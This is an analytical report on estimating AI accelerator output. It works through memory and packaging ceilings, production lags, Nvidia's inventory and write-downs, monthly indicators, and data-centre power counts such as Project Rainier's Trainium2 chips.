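| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
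| 2024 | $2.5B | $3.5B | $4.9B | $7.5B | $18.4B |
| 2025 | $6.5B | $7.9B | $9.5B | $11.2B | $35.1B |

Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than any single quarter, since it checked the quarterly path against Micron's annual figures.

### A memory ceiling for the B300

The calculation below covers the same quarter as the packaging ceiling, Nvidia's quarter ending in October 2025, so it uses the HBM market for June to August. For Nvidia's share, it uses TrendForce's estimate of 68% of HBM by value in 2025, because using Epoch AI's estimate would again be circular.

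| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM market, June to August 2025 | ⅓ × $7.9B + ⅔ × $9.5B | $9.0B |
| Nvidia's share | × 68% | $6.1B |
| Allowance for failed packages | × 95% | $5.8B |
| Memory in one B300 | 288 GB × $15 | $4,320 |
| Maximum number of B300s | $5.8B ÷ $4,320 | 1.34 million |

Nvidia also sold chips with less memory that quarter, including the B200 (192 gigabytes) and the H200 (141 gigabytes). With the mix of chips estimated from revenue, the average package had about 245 gigabytes, which raises the ceiling to about 1.58 million packages. That happens to equal the packaging ceiling. Some of the gap between this ceiling and the revenue estimate of 1.05 million is probably memory in chips that Nvidia had made but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025.

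The $15 per gigabyte used here and in the TPU calculation may be a little high. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) gives roughly $1.50 per gigabit, or $12 per gigabyte, for Samsung's HBM3E, the generation used in the B300. The 2025 price was probably somewhat higher, because TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast a small price drop for 2026. At $12, the ceiling would be 1.68 million B300s, and at $20, 1.01 million.

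Price changes over time are a bigger risk to the estimate than this uncertainty about the price level. If HBM prices double while suppliers make the same number of gigabytes, the market doubles in dollars, but the ceiling on chip shipments should not change.

| Case | HBM market | Price per gigabyte | B300 ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rise | $9.0B | $15 | 1.34 million |
| Analyst updates both figures | $17.9B | $30 | 1.34 million |
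| Analyst updates only the market | $17.9B | $15 | 2.68 million |
| Analyst updates only the price | $9.0B | $30 | 0.67 million |

If memory prices double while output stays flat, the market's dollar value also doubles. An analyst who divides that new value by last year's price would wrongly conclude that twice as many chips were possible. Dividing last year's market value by the new price can put the ceiling below the true number of chips.

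### How memory became the tighter limit in 2025

The B300 takes up the same area on a packaging wafer as the B200 but has 50% more memory. As Nvidia switched to the B300 in 2025, it needed much more HBM but no more packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's HBM use nearly tripled that year, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the HBM market only doubled.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of HBM | Their share of CoWoS capacity |
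| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 64% | 98% |
| Q1 2025 | 85% | 99% |
| Q3 2025 | 92% | 86% |
| Q4 2025 | 97% | 84% |

SK hynix and Micron had sold out of HBM for 2025, and Nvidia said it was ordering early to secure components with long lead times. This is better evidence of a shortage than the rising share of HBM bought by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Their share would have risen in 2025 even if supply had been ample, because US export controls on HBM took effect in December 2024 and cut Chinese purchases.

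The 97% also depends on how Epoch AI treats memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet used. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes about three-quarters of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs, assumes that half of the GPU raw materials was HBM, and assigns 70% of that HBM to the fourth quarter. Those assumptions add about $1 billion of HBM, which raises the designers' share by 9 percentage points. If HBM made up only 30% of the raw materials, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the share would be about 93%. Memory would still look tighter than packaging, but by less.

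The choice of supply period also matters. Epoch AI's other version of the analysis counts the HBM sold from about November 2024 to November 2025, which came to $31.6 billion instead of $35 billion. The market is growing so fast that moving the window by eight weeks changes the denominator by about a tenth.

For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI's shares by customer are close to TrendForce's.

| Customer | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
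| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 5% |

The agreement on Nvidia is reassuring, though one percentage point of the market is $350 million, which would buy enough memory for about 81,000 B300s at $15 per gigabyte. The AMD estimates differ much more in relative terms, since AMD would have used over 40% more memory with 10% of the market than with 7%. TrendForce also leaves half as much of the market for everyone else, which matters when estimating smaller designers' output from the remainder.

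These shares go out of date quickly. According to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42% of HBM demand in 2027 and Google for 31%, up from 22% in 2026. An analyst who still gave Nvidia 68% in 2027 would set its ceiling about 60% too high. (TrendForce's 2025 shares are by value, and the later ones may be by volume, so part of the change could be a change of measure.)

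### The unexplained memory of late 2024

In the fourth quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign about $2.65 billion of a $7.5 billion HBM market to any of the four designers. It gives this share as 36% in its methodology and about 38% in its FAQ. The unassigned amount can include memory bought by other designers, stock held by suppliers and errors in the model.

Chinese stockpiling probably explains much of the remainder. The United States was about to restrict HBM exports, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around seven million stacks to Chinese companies in December. Epoch AI assumes these were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks, the size used in Huawei's Ascend 910B, at $12 to $15 per gigabyte. They would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or about half to two-thirds of the remainder. If they were 24-gigabyte stacks, they would have cost $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, nearly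 all of the remainder. Seven million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million chips with four stacks each, far more than Chinese firms were likely to build at once.

The size of the remainder is weaker evidence of stockpiling than it appears. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 64% to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, so roughly a third of the market was already unaccounted for before the December rush. The remainder rose by about $1 billion between the third and fourth quarters, less than the estimated value of Samsung's December exports alone. If both figures are right, other buyers' purchases or the model's errors must have shrunk.

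The remainder then fell to about $940 million, or 15% of the market, in the first quarter of 2025, just after the controls took effect. This drop supports the stockpiling explanation better, because Chinese buyers are the group most likely to have left the market then.

The market total may also be too low. If Counterpoint missed part of Samsung's December sales, it overstated SK hynix's share, and dividing SK hynix's revenue by that share would understate the market. The true remainder would then have been larger than $2.65 billion.

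### Disclosures and prices in late 2026

Estimating the market from SK hynix's accounts has become harder. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won, about $78 billion, for the third quarter of 2026, but gave no figure for HBM. The 40% ratio from 2024 is no longer usable, because prices for ordinary DRAM have risen much faster than prices for HBM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) attributes the slower rise in HBM prices to annual contracts. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 server memory was earning more than a wafer of HBM.

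The old ratio gives an implausibly high estimate. If three-quarters of SK hynix's revenue came from DRAM and 40% of that from HBM, the company sold about $23.5 billion of HBM in the quarter. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that Nomura gives SK hynix almost half the HBM market, so the whole market would be at least $47 billion for the quarter, more than in all of 2025. At TrendForce's average price for 2026, that would be enough memory for 12 million B300s in three months.

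SK hynix's growth also shows that revenue may rise sharply with little increase in volume. Its total revenue rose 32% from the previous quarter, while its DRAM prices rose by a high-twenties percentage and its prices for NAND flash storage by a mid-twenties percentage, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). Volume can therefore have grown by only a few per cent, or slightly more after allowing for unfavourable exchange rates.

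HBM prices are now catching up. SK hynix expects HBM4, its newest generation, to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The table converts the published prices to dollars per gigabyte. The SK hynix prices come from the investment bank Cantor, as reported by 박 (2026) in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*.

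| Memory | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All HBM, TrendForce average | $13.36 | $29.60 |
| HBM4, TrendForce | at least $16.40 | $24–44 |
| HBM4 from SK hynix, Cantor | – | $32 for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom, $40 for AMD |
| HBM4 from Samsung, reported asking price | – | about $36–39 |
| HBM3E from Samsung, reported | about $12 | – |

The 2026 figures are consistent with each other. TrendForce says HBM4 makes up 31% of this year's shipments, so its average price implies about $12 per gigabyte for the rest, the same as the reported Samsung price. The 2027 figures are forecasts, requests or hearsay from a trade show. TrendForce expects the average to rise 122%, but it also relayed a UBS forecast of 79% and other analysts' expectations of a little over 50%. Applied to the same 2026 average, these forecasts give prices from $20 to almost $30 per gigabyte, so the same 2027 HBM budget could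 buy about 50% more memory at the lowest price than at the highest.

Customers also pay different prices for memory. If Cantor's figures are right, AMD pays 25% more than Nvidia, so an analyst who used Nvidia's price would set AMD's ceiling 25% too high.

Supply will grow much more slowly than these prices. TrendForce expects Samsung and SK hynix to increase their stacking capacity from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, a rise of 42%, while CoWoS-type packaging grows by 83%. If HBM output grew in line with stacking capacity and prices rose 122%, HBM revenue would more than triple, while the number of gigabytes sold would rise only 42%. TrendForce's forecast leaves out Micron's capacity, but memory seems likely to remain a tighter limit than packaging.

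Memory suppliers describe memory as a limit on AI chip supply. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix's management said customers wanted more than twice what it could deliver and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. Manish Bhatia, Micron's president, called memory "the chief constraint in AI" in an interview reported in The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (2026). Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, but most of the recent growth in Nvidia's supply commitments was for memory, which supports their claims.

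### Effects on other estimates

Higher memory prices also distort counts based on production cost. At $29.60 per gigabyte, the 192 gigabytes in a TPU v7 would cost about $5,700 instead of $2,880. If Broadcom kept a 60% margin on the whole chip, the chip's price would rise from $12,700 to about $19,700, and an analyst who kept using the old price would overcount TPUs by 55%. For a B300, the same increase in the average memory price would add about $4,700 to the production cost, or 11% of the estimated selling price. That makes Bloomberg's report that Nvidia planned to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027 plausible.

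Cloud companies' spending also becomes a worse guide to chip purchases. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will rise 50% in 2027, with memory's share going from 47% to 68%. For every $100 spent in 2026, $53 went on things other than memory. In 2027 the total would be $150, but only $48 would be left for everything else. An analyst who scaled chip purchases with total spending would forecast a 50% increase even though non-memory spending would fall. These spending figures are hard to reconcile with TrendForce's own forecast that AI chip shipments will grow by 54%, unless the memory share includes the HBM inside the chips.

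Chip designers are also responding by putting less memory in each chip, which changes another input to the formula. A chip with eight 12-layer stacks of 36 gigabytes has 288 gigabytes. With eight-layer stacks of the same dies it would have 192, so the same memory supply would be enough for 50% more chips. Each stack needs a base die however many layers it has, so TrendForce expects eight-layer HBM to cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026). At those prices, a given HBM budget would buy memory for 25% to 36% more chips.

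TrendForce expects eight-layer HBM4 to overtake the 12-layer version in the second half of 2027. SK hynix said the denser dies in the next generation, HBM4E, would offset much of the reduction in memory. Analysts will therefore need to check the memory in each version of a chip, because a ceiling based on an older specification could fall below actual production. Cantor's contacts said Nvidia preferred eight layers to keep its shipments at about 15 million GPUs, but did not specify whether that meant packages or dies.

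## Production lags, inventories and monthly figures

A chip sold in August contains silicon that TSMC finished around May or June, because the dies must be packaged, assembled and tested before the seller can deliver the chip and book the revenue. When sales grow by 20% a quarter, an analyst who ignores this delay uses a larger factory capacity than TSMC had when it made the chips, and so sets the upper limit on shipments too high.

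### Splitting one quarter's chips between two

Epoch AI assumes that a company sells a chip about 10 weeks after TSMC finishes its logic wafer and about 8 weeks after packaging begins. It also assumes an 8-week lag for HBM. These figures are rough, with ranges of 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for HBM.

If a company sells chips at a constant rate over a 13-week quarter, chips sold in the first 10 weeks use wafers from the previous quarter, and chips sold in the last three weeks use wafers from the same quarter. So 10/13 of the logic, or 77%, comes from the previous quarter. For packaging and HBM the fraction is 8/13, or 62%, which Epoch AI rounds up to two-thirds. The table splits the 1.05 million packages that the revenue method gave for Nvidia's quarter to October 2025.

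| Input | Assumed lag | Made in the previous quarter | Made in the same quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic wafers | 10 weeks | 808,000 | 242,000 |
| Logic wafers | 12 weeks | 969,000 | 81,000 |
| Packaging and HBM | 8 weeks, rounded to two-thirds | 700,000 | 350,000 |
| Packaging and HBM | 8 weeks, exact | 646,000 | 404,000 |

The table includes a 12-week row because Epoch AI gives 12 weeks for logic in its FAQ but 10 in its methodology. Using 12 weeks instead of 10 moves enough wafers for 161,000 chips from one quarter to another.

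An analyst can also reverse the split to estimate how many chips entered packaging in a quarter, by adding a third of that quarter's sales to two-thirds of the next quarter's. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI estimates sales of 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 chips in the four quarters of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. By those figures, about 372,000 chips entered packaging in the last quarter of 2025, 11% more than Amazon received. Over the whole year, 1.2 million chips entered packaging and 1.09 million arrived, which is also a gap of 11%.

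The estimate for the latest quarter therefore always depends on a forecast. The 390,000 has an uncertainty of 30% either way, so between 294,000 and 450,000 Trainium2 chips could have entered packaging in late 2025, even if every sales figure for 2025 is exact.

### Turning inventory dollars into units

For Nvidia there is an alternative to forecasting the next quarter, which is to count the chips it has made but not yet sold. Nvidia publishes the value of its inventory, split into raw materials, work in process (unfinished goods) and finished goods. It records them at what they cost to make, so the formula uses the production cost, built up from parts as for the TPU:

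units = inventory value × GPU share ÷ production cost per chip

Nvidia (2026) reported inventories of $21.4 billion on 25 January 2026, made up of $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in work in process and $8.8 billion in finished goods. These figures cover everything Nvidia makes, so Epoch AI assumes that GPUs account for 70% to 80% of the total, in line with their share of revenue. Epoch AI also subtracts the 700,000 unsold H200s that Reuters reported, at $3,480 each, before dividing the rest of the finished goods among Blackwell chips.

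The table below uses 75% for the GPU share and $7,500 for the cost of a Blackwell GPU. That cost is approximate, based on a B200 at about $6,400 and a B300 whose memory costs about $1,400 more.

| Stage | Value | Conversion | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw materials | $3.8B | 75% for GPUs, half of that HBM, ÷ $4,320 per B300 | Memory for 330,000 B300s |
| Work in process | $8.8B | 75% for GPUs, ÷ $5,500 | 1.2 million Blackwells, of which 360,000 are still only dies |
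| Finished goods, H200 | $2.45B | $3,480 each | 700,000 (the reported number) |
| Finished goods, Blackwell | $6.35B | 75% for GPUs, ÷ $7,500 | 635,000 |

Dividing the value of the finished Blackwells by their selling price of about $43,000 would instead give 111,000 units, less than a fifth of the number in the table.

Work in process is the hardest inventory balance to convert into chip counts, because a bare pair of dies costs far less than a nearly finished package. Epoch AI estimates that a GPU spends one to four weeks in wafer testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final testing, so roughly 70% of unfinished units should already contain memory. If those units are worth $7,500 each and the other 30% are only dies, worth about $830 per package, the average unit is worth $5,500. Valuing every unit at $7,500 would lower the count from 1.2 million to 880,000.

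An example in the FAQ assumes that Blackwells in work in process have used logic wafers but no packaging or HBM. That can't be true of the whole work-in-process balance, because at $830 of dies per package, $6.6 billion would cover about eight million packages, more than seven quarters of sales at the October 2025 rate.

Even the lower count looks high compared with what Nvidia sold next. Epoch AI assumes that finished goods and nearly complete work in process are sold within about a quarter. The two Blackwell rows add up to 1.8 million chips, but Nvidia's compute revenue for February to April 2026 was $60.4 billion, equivalent to only about 1.4 million chips at $43,000 each. Some of the stock may have taken longer to sell, but the assumed cost of $7,500 per chip is probably also too low, because it covers a bare package and Nvidia increasingly sells Blackwells in larger systems with CPUs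 and other parts. At a 75% gross margin, a price of $43,000 implies a cost of $10,750, which would reduce the count of finished Blackwells from 635,000 to about 443,000. However, $10,750 is probably too high for inventory, because Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) includes warranty provisions, tariffs and shipping in the cost of sales.

Raw materials should not be included in the chip count, because TSMC may not package the memory among them for months. They still matter for the HBM ceiling, because they include memory Nvidia has already bought.

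The date of the balance causes a smaller error. Nvidia's fiscal year ended almost four weeks after the calendar year, so some of the work in process was for January. Epoch AI assigns all of it to the last quarter of 2025 and accepts that this may overstate that quarter's figure.

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that inventory rose from $25.8 billion in April to $31.6 billion by 26 July 2026, which the company attributed to preparations for Vera Rubin. Converting the extra $5.8 billion into units would require a breakdown by production stage and a production cost for Rubin, and memory prices were rising at the same time. The total can still be used for a rough check on the model's lags. Nvidia's cost of sales that quarter was $24.1 billion, or $1.85 billion a week, so it held about 17 weeks' worth of goods, or about 14 weeks' worth at the following quarter's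 higher cost of sales. Both figures exceed the model's 8 to 10 weeks, partly because they include memory waiting for packaging and finished goods waiting for delivery. The model's lags are therefore better read as the time a chip takes without delays.

The method works less well for other companies. AMD had $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, but that inventory includes both GPUs and server CPUs. Epoch AI estimates the GPU share at between 15% and 70%, so AMD's unsold GPUs could be worth anywhere from $375 million to $1.75 billion. The method can't be used for Google and Amazon, because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips.

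### What the H20 write-down confirms

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for exports of the H20 to China. Nvidia could no longer sell its H20 inventory and wrote it down. Epoch AI divides the $1.9 billion write-down by its estimate of the H20's production cost and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Outside reports of the number of H20s affected by the controls gave the same range.

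The match implies a production cost of between $2,700 and $3,200 per H20. This is one of the few cases where anyone can check a cost estimate against a company's accounts, and it supports the overall estimate for a Hopper-generation chip. It doesn't test the separate estimates for silicon, memory and packaging, since one could be too high and another too low. It also doesn't test the cost of a Blackwell, which has twice the silicon and a newer packaging process. If the outside reports were also based on the write-down and a guess at the cost, the match is only weak evidence for the estimate.

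The match also assumes that the $1.9 billion was all finished chips. If a fifth of it was loose memory and unfinished parts, the rest would cover only 480,000 to 560,000 H20s. The choice of figure matters even more, because Nvidia's total charge of $4.5 billion included commitments to buy parts as well as stock. An analyst who divided the whole charge by the production cost would get 1.4 to 1.7 million chips.

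A later sale gives a second check. Nvidia (2025) sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the quarter to July 2025 and released $180 million that it had set aside against H20 inventory. If the $180 million was the full cost of the chips it sold, cost was 28% of the price, close to what Nvidia's usual margin implies. At the midpoint of the cost range, $2,900 per chip, the customer would have bought about 62,000 chips at roughly $10,500 each, within the revenue method's range of $10,000 to $15,000 for the H20. The check fails if Nvidia had written down only some of those chips or only part of their cost.

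The write-down also shows how far production and shipments can diverge. Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of the stranded chips were completed in the same quarter, or about 450,000 if the total was 650,000. On those figures, Nvidia made 800,000 H20s that quarter, and fewer than half of them appeared in its revenue. The monthly timing is a guess, based on the idea that most earlier H20s had been sold.

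Chips that a company has written down can still sell later. AMD reversed $360 million of its $800 million charge for the MI308 in late 2025, after it received export licences and sold some of the stock. An analyst who had already added the written-down chips to production would count them twice by adding the later sales.

### The unsold H200s

The evidence for the 700,000 H200s is weaker, because it comes from one news report and no accounting entry confirms it. The chips would make up about 28% of Nvidia's finished goods, which is possible but doesn't confirm the number. Epoch AI estimates, with what it calls significant uncertainty, that 45% of them were produced in the third quarter of 2025 and the rest across the other three quarters. It assumes that Nvidia would not hold popular chips for long and that production lines were shifting to Blackwell by the end of the year.

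A count based on revenue misses these chips in 2025 and may pick them up more than a year later. Nvidia received a licence in February 2026 to ship small numbers of H200s to China, but had earned nothing from it by the time of the annual report. In the quarter to July 2026, Hopper shipments to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. They reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). At $26,000 per chip, revenue from the two quarters represents at most about 126,000 chips. Even if all of them came from the old stock, they would make up only 18% of the 700,000.

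Nvidia may have sold others outside China, where older Hopper chips were still in demand. Revenue figures don't show when TSMC made these chips, so an analyst who applied the usual eight-week lag to the October 2026 sales would wrongly conclude that old chips were packaged in the summer of 2026.

### Calendar quarters and the extra week

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October. AMD's end within a few days of the end of the calendar quarter, and a recent Broadcom quarter ended on 2 August. Adding up the makers' latest reports therefore combines figures that cover different months.

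The usual correction assumes constant sales within each fiscal quarter and weights by days. The third calendar quarter of 2026 contains 26 days of Nvidia's quarter to July and 66 days of its quarter to October, and each of those fiscal quarters had 91 days. Data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion in one and $107.6 billion in the other:

$89.0B × 26/91 + $107.6B × 66/91 = $103.5B

The calendar figure is 4% below the fiscal one. With faster growth the correction would be larger.

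Nvidia's quarter ending on 31 January 2027 has 14 weeks instead of 13. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, which is 12% more than the previous quarter. Weekly revenue would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, with a range of 1% to 7%. An analyst who forgot the extra week when converting to calendar quarters would put Nvidia's revenue for October to December 2026 at $127.5 billion instead of $120.7 billion. At the October quarter's ratio of revenue to chips, the error is about 100,000 packages. Growth in the quarter to April 2027 will look too low unless it is adjusted, because a 13-week quarter will follow a 14-week one.

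To get monthly figures, an analyst has to interpolate, filling in values between known ones by assuming a pattern. Splitting each quarter's total evenly across its months is simplest, but it makes sales jump at the start of every quarter and stay flat in between. Assuming steady growth removes the jumps. Epoch AI's monthly estimates of packaging capacity use a similar assumption. None of these monthly values is observed, and their smoothness comes entirely from the assumption.

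### Monthly series that could shape a quarter

Several official monthly series relate to AI chips, so an analyst could use their movements to divide a quarterly total among its months. All of them include much besides AI chips.

| Series | What it contains besides AI chips | When it moves relative to a chip sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's monthly revenue | Processors for phones, computers and cars, on every manufacturing process | About two months before |
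| Monthly revenue of Taiwanese server makers | Ordinary servers, laptops, phones, and the other parts of AI servers | Usually after |
| South Korea's chip exports | Ordinary DRAM, flash storage and other chips | Two months or more before |
| Customs data on servers | Ordinary servers and other computers, CPUs, memory and storage | Usually after |

TSMC publishes each month's revenue around the tenth of the following month, as a single total in Taiwan dollars with no breakdown by process or customer. Epoch AI estimates that the four large AI chip designers used $7.0 billion of logic wafers and $8.3 billion of packaging in 2025, together about an eighth of TSMC's revenue of roughly $122 billion. If AI chip output rose by 20% in a month and nothing else changed, TSMC's revenue would rise by only about 2.5%. A new iPhone or a change in the exchange rate could easily hide an increase that small.

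Taiwan also requires its listed companies to publish monthly revenue, which covers server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn. These companies are closer to the AI business, but their revenue also includes other products, such as the iPhones Foxconn assembles and the laptops Quanta makes. A server maker that buys GPUs and resells them inside a rack books the price of the GPUs as revenue, but if the customer supplies the GPUs, the maker books little more than an assembly fee. A change of contract can therefore move its revenue sharply while the number of chips stays the same. Adding up the revenue of several makers can also count the same GPU twice, once on a board that one company sells to another and again in the finished rack.

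One such company could still be informative, because Nvidia's sales are concentrated. Nvidia earned 22% of its revenue in the year to January 2026 from one direct customer and 14% from another. Its direct customers include server makers, distributors and cloud companies, but Nvidia does not name these two.

South Korea's trade figures come out fastest, with partial results published during the month. They can reflect HBM from SK hynix and Samsung but not from Micron, which makes its HBM elsewhere. The headline figure is in dollars, so it rises with memory prices even when volumes hardly change. Memory exports to Taiwan are a better guide than the total, since TSMC does most of its packaging there. But a buyer may store the HBM for months, as Nvidia's raw materials inventory shows.

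Customs data on servers can count the same hardware more than once, for example when a board travels from Taiwan to Mexico and then enters the United States inside a rack. A server assembled in Texas never appears as an imported server, although its parts may appear under other headings. Under the licence of February 2026, H200s for China must pass through an inspection in the United States, so they can enter US import figures without running in an American data centre. Nvidia's revenue by region does not solve this problem, because Nvidia assigns sales by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, and the chips may go elsewhere.

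### Spreading one quarter over three months

TSMC's revenue is the easiest of these series to try, since it comes from one company and has a known lag. The calculation gives each month a share of the quarterly total in proportion to the indicator:

units in a month = quarterly units × indicator for that month ÷ sum of the indicator over the three months

Nvidia's quarter to October 2025 covers roughly August, September and October. With a two-month lag, these months correspond to TSMC's revenue in June, July and August, which was NT$263.7 billion, NT$323.2 billion and NT$335.8 billion. June accounts for 28.6% of the total, so the estimate for August is 28.6% of the 1.05 million packages, or about 300,000. The table repeats the calculation with shorter lags and compares the results with estimates based on interpolated packaging capacity and on steady growth of 25% a quarter, the rate at which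 Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew that quarter.

| Method | August | September | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | 350,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Steady growth of 25% a quarter | 325,000 | 349,000 | 376,000 |
| Packaging capacity, two months earlier | 333,000 | 350,000 | 367,000 |
| TSMC revenue, two months earlier | 300,000 | 368,000 | 382,000 |
| TSMC revenue, one month earlier | 343,000 | 356,000 | 351,000 |
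| TSMC revenue, same month | 341,000 | 336,000 | 373,000 |

With the two-month lag, the August figure is 14% below the even split. Changing the lag by one month removes almost all of that difference, and the lag is uncertain by about a month.

The August figure is low because TSMC's revenue fell 18% from May to June. If AI chips brought in about an eighth of its revenue, the fall was larger than their whole contribution, so other products or the timing of deliveries must explain at least part of it. But the formula assigns the entire drop to Nvidia.

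TSMC's revenue also fails a simpler test, a comparison with Nvidia's reported quarterly sales. It fell by about 3% from March–May to June–August 2025, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 25% over the matching quarters two months later, from May–July to August–October. Because TSMC's revenue moved in the opposite direction to Nvidia's over a whole quarter, it is a poor guide to Nvidia's sales in individual months.

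Assuming steady growth is therefore the most defensible way to spread this quarter's total across its months, although it will miss any real jump, such as one caused by a delayed product or a rush of deliveries before the accounts close. The choice of method hardly matters when converting Nvidia's sales to calendar quarters, because only October has to move and the estimates for that month differ by at most 32,000 chips, or 3% of the quarter's total.

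## Counting from data centres, company remarks and analyst reports

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud business and uses some of them itself, so analysts have no sales revenue to divide by a price. Its published figures also combine several products. In February 2026 Amazon said that Trainium and Graviton (its server CPU) together brought in more than $10 billion a year. In April it said its chips business had passed $20 billion, but that total included a third product, Nitro. Huawei doesn't publish figures that analysts can use. For chips like these, analysts count the buildings that house them, interpret executives' remarks or compare other analysts' estimates.

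### From a building to a chip count

Counting from buildings takes two steps:

chips at a site = power for computing ÷ power per chip

total chips = chips at known sites ÷ those sites' share of all chips

Power for computing, or IT power, excludes cooling and lighting. Epoch AI assumes that a site's total power is 1.2 times its IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. An analyst who used total power instead of IT power in the first formula would therefore overcount chips by 20% to 40%.

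Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database estimates IT power mostly from cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Satellite images show the cooling units on roofs or beside buildings, and Epoch AI estimates their capacity from the number and size of their fans. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow in a permit. Permits for diesel generators can also be used to estimate power, since a site's backup power often approximates its peak demand.

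This method can go badly wrong if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Where it has another figure to compare, its estimates are 77% to 118% of that figure, but it had tuned the model to those same sites. It claims more broadly that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, outsiders would struggle to repeat the work because Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately.

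The power needed per chip is easier to check. CoreWeave, a cloud company that mostly rents out Nvidia GPUs, disclosed that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all of those GPUs were H100s or H200s. An H100 uses 700 watts by itself, 1,275 with its share of the rest of the server, and 1,454 with a further 14% for other equipment. That total is about 1% below CoreWeave's figure, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip ownership.

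The type of chip matters much more. A B300 needs about 2,260 watts by the same reasoning, so 100 megawatts could power 68,000 H100s or 44,000 B300s. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building contains, it infers them from its own estimates of what the owner was buying a quarter earlier, so a facility count is only partly independent of the sales estimates it might be used to check.

Scaling up to a world total is harder still. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so an analyst would have to multiply the tracked total by between 1.3 and 3.3. Epoch AI calculated this coverage by dividing the tracked total by its own estimate of chip sales, so using the coverage figure to estimate world sales would be circular.

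### Trainium2 and Project Rainier

In early January 2026, Epoch AI published its first estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips, about 2.5 million. It based the estimate on Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI tracks two of these sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison County, Mississippi. A month after the estimate, Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI adopted that figure in March, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

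After Amazon's announcement, Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had 714,000 chips and Mississippi had 320,000 at the end of 2025, or 1.03 million in all. It assumed that Rainier held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and, as a rough guess, that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. The table shows 1.03 million divided by the product of these two shares, which gives an estimate of all Trainium2 chips.

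| Shares assumed | The two sites' share of all Trainium2 | Total Trainium2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both at the top (85% × 90%) | 77% | 1.35 million |
| Both in the middle (77.5% × 75%) | 58% | 1.78 million |
| Both at the bottom (70% × 60%) | 42% | 2.46 million |

Epoch AI's simulation of the same inputs gave 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's first estimate of 2.5 million matches the bottom row, although it hasn't said which shares it used in January.

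With Amazon's total of 1.4 million, the two sites would have held 74% of the chips. If Epoch AI had also counted about a million chips there in January, the 2.5 million total implied a share of only 41%. Overcounting at the two sites can't explain the whole error, because 41% of 1.4 million is only about 580,000 chips, well below the 750,000 that Epoch AI thinks the sites already had by the middle of 2025. The main mistake was therefore the assumption about how many chips were elsewhere.

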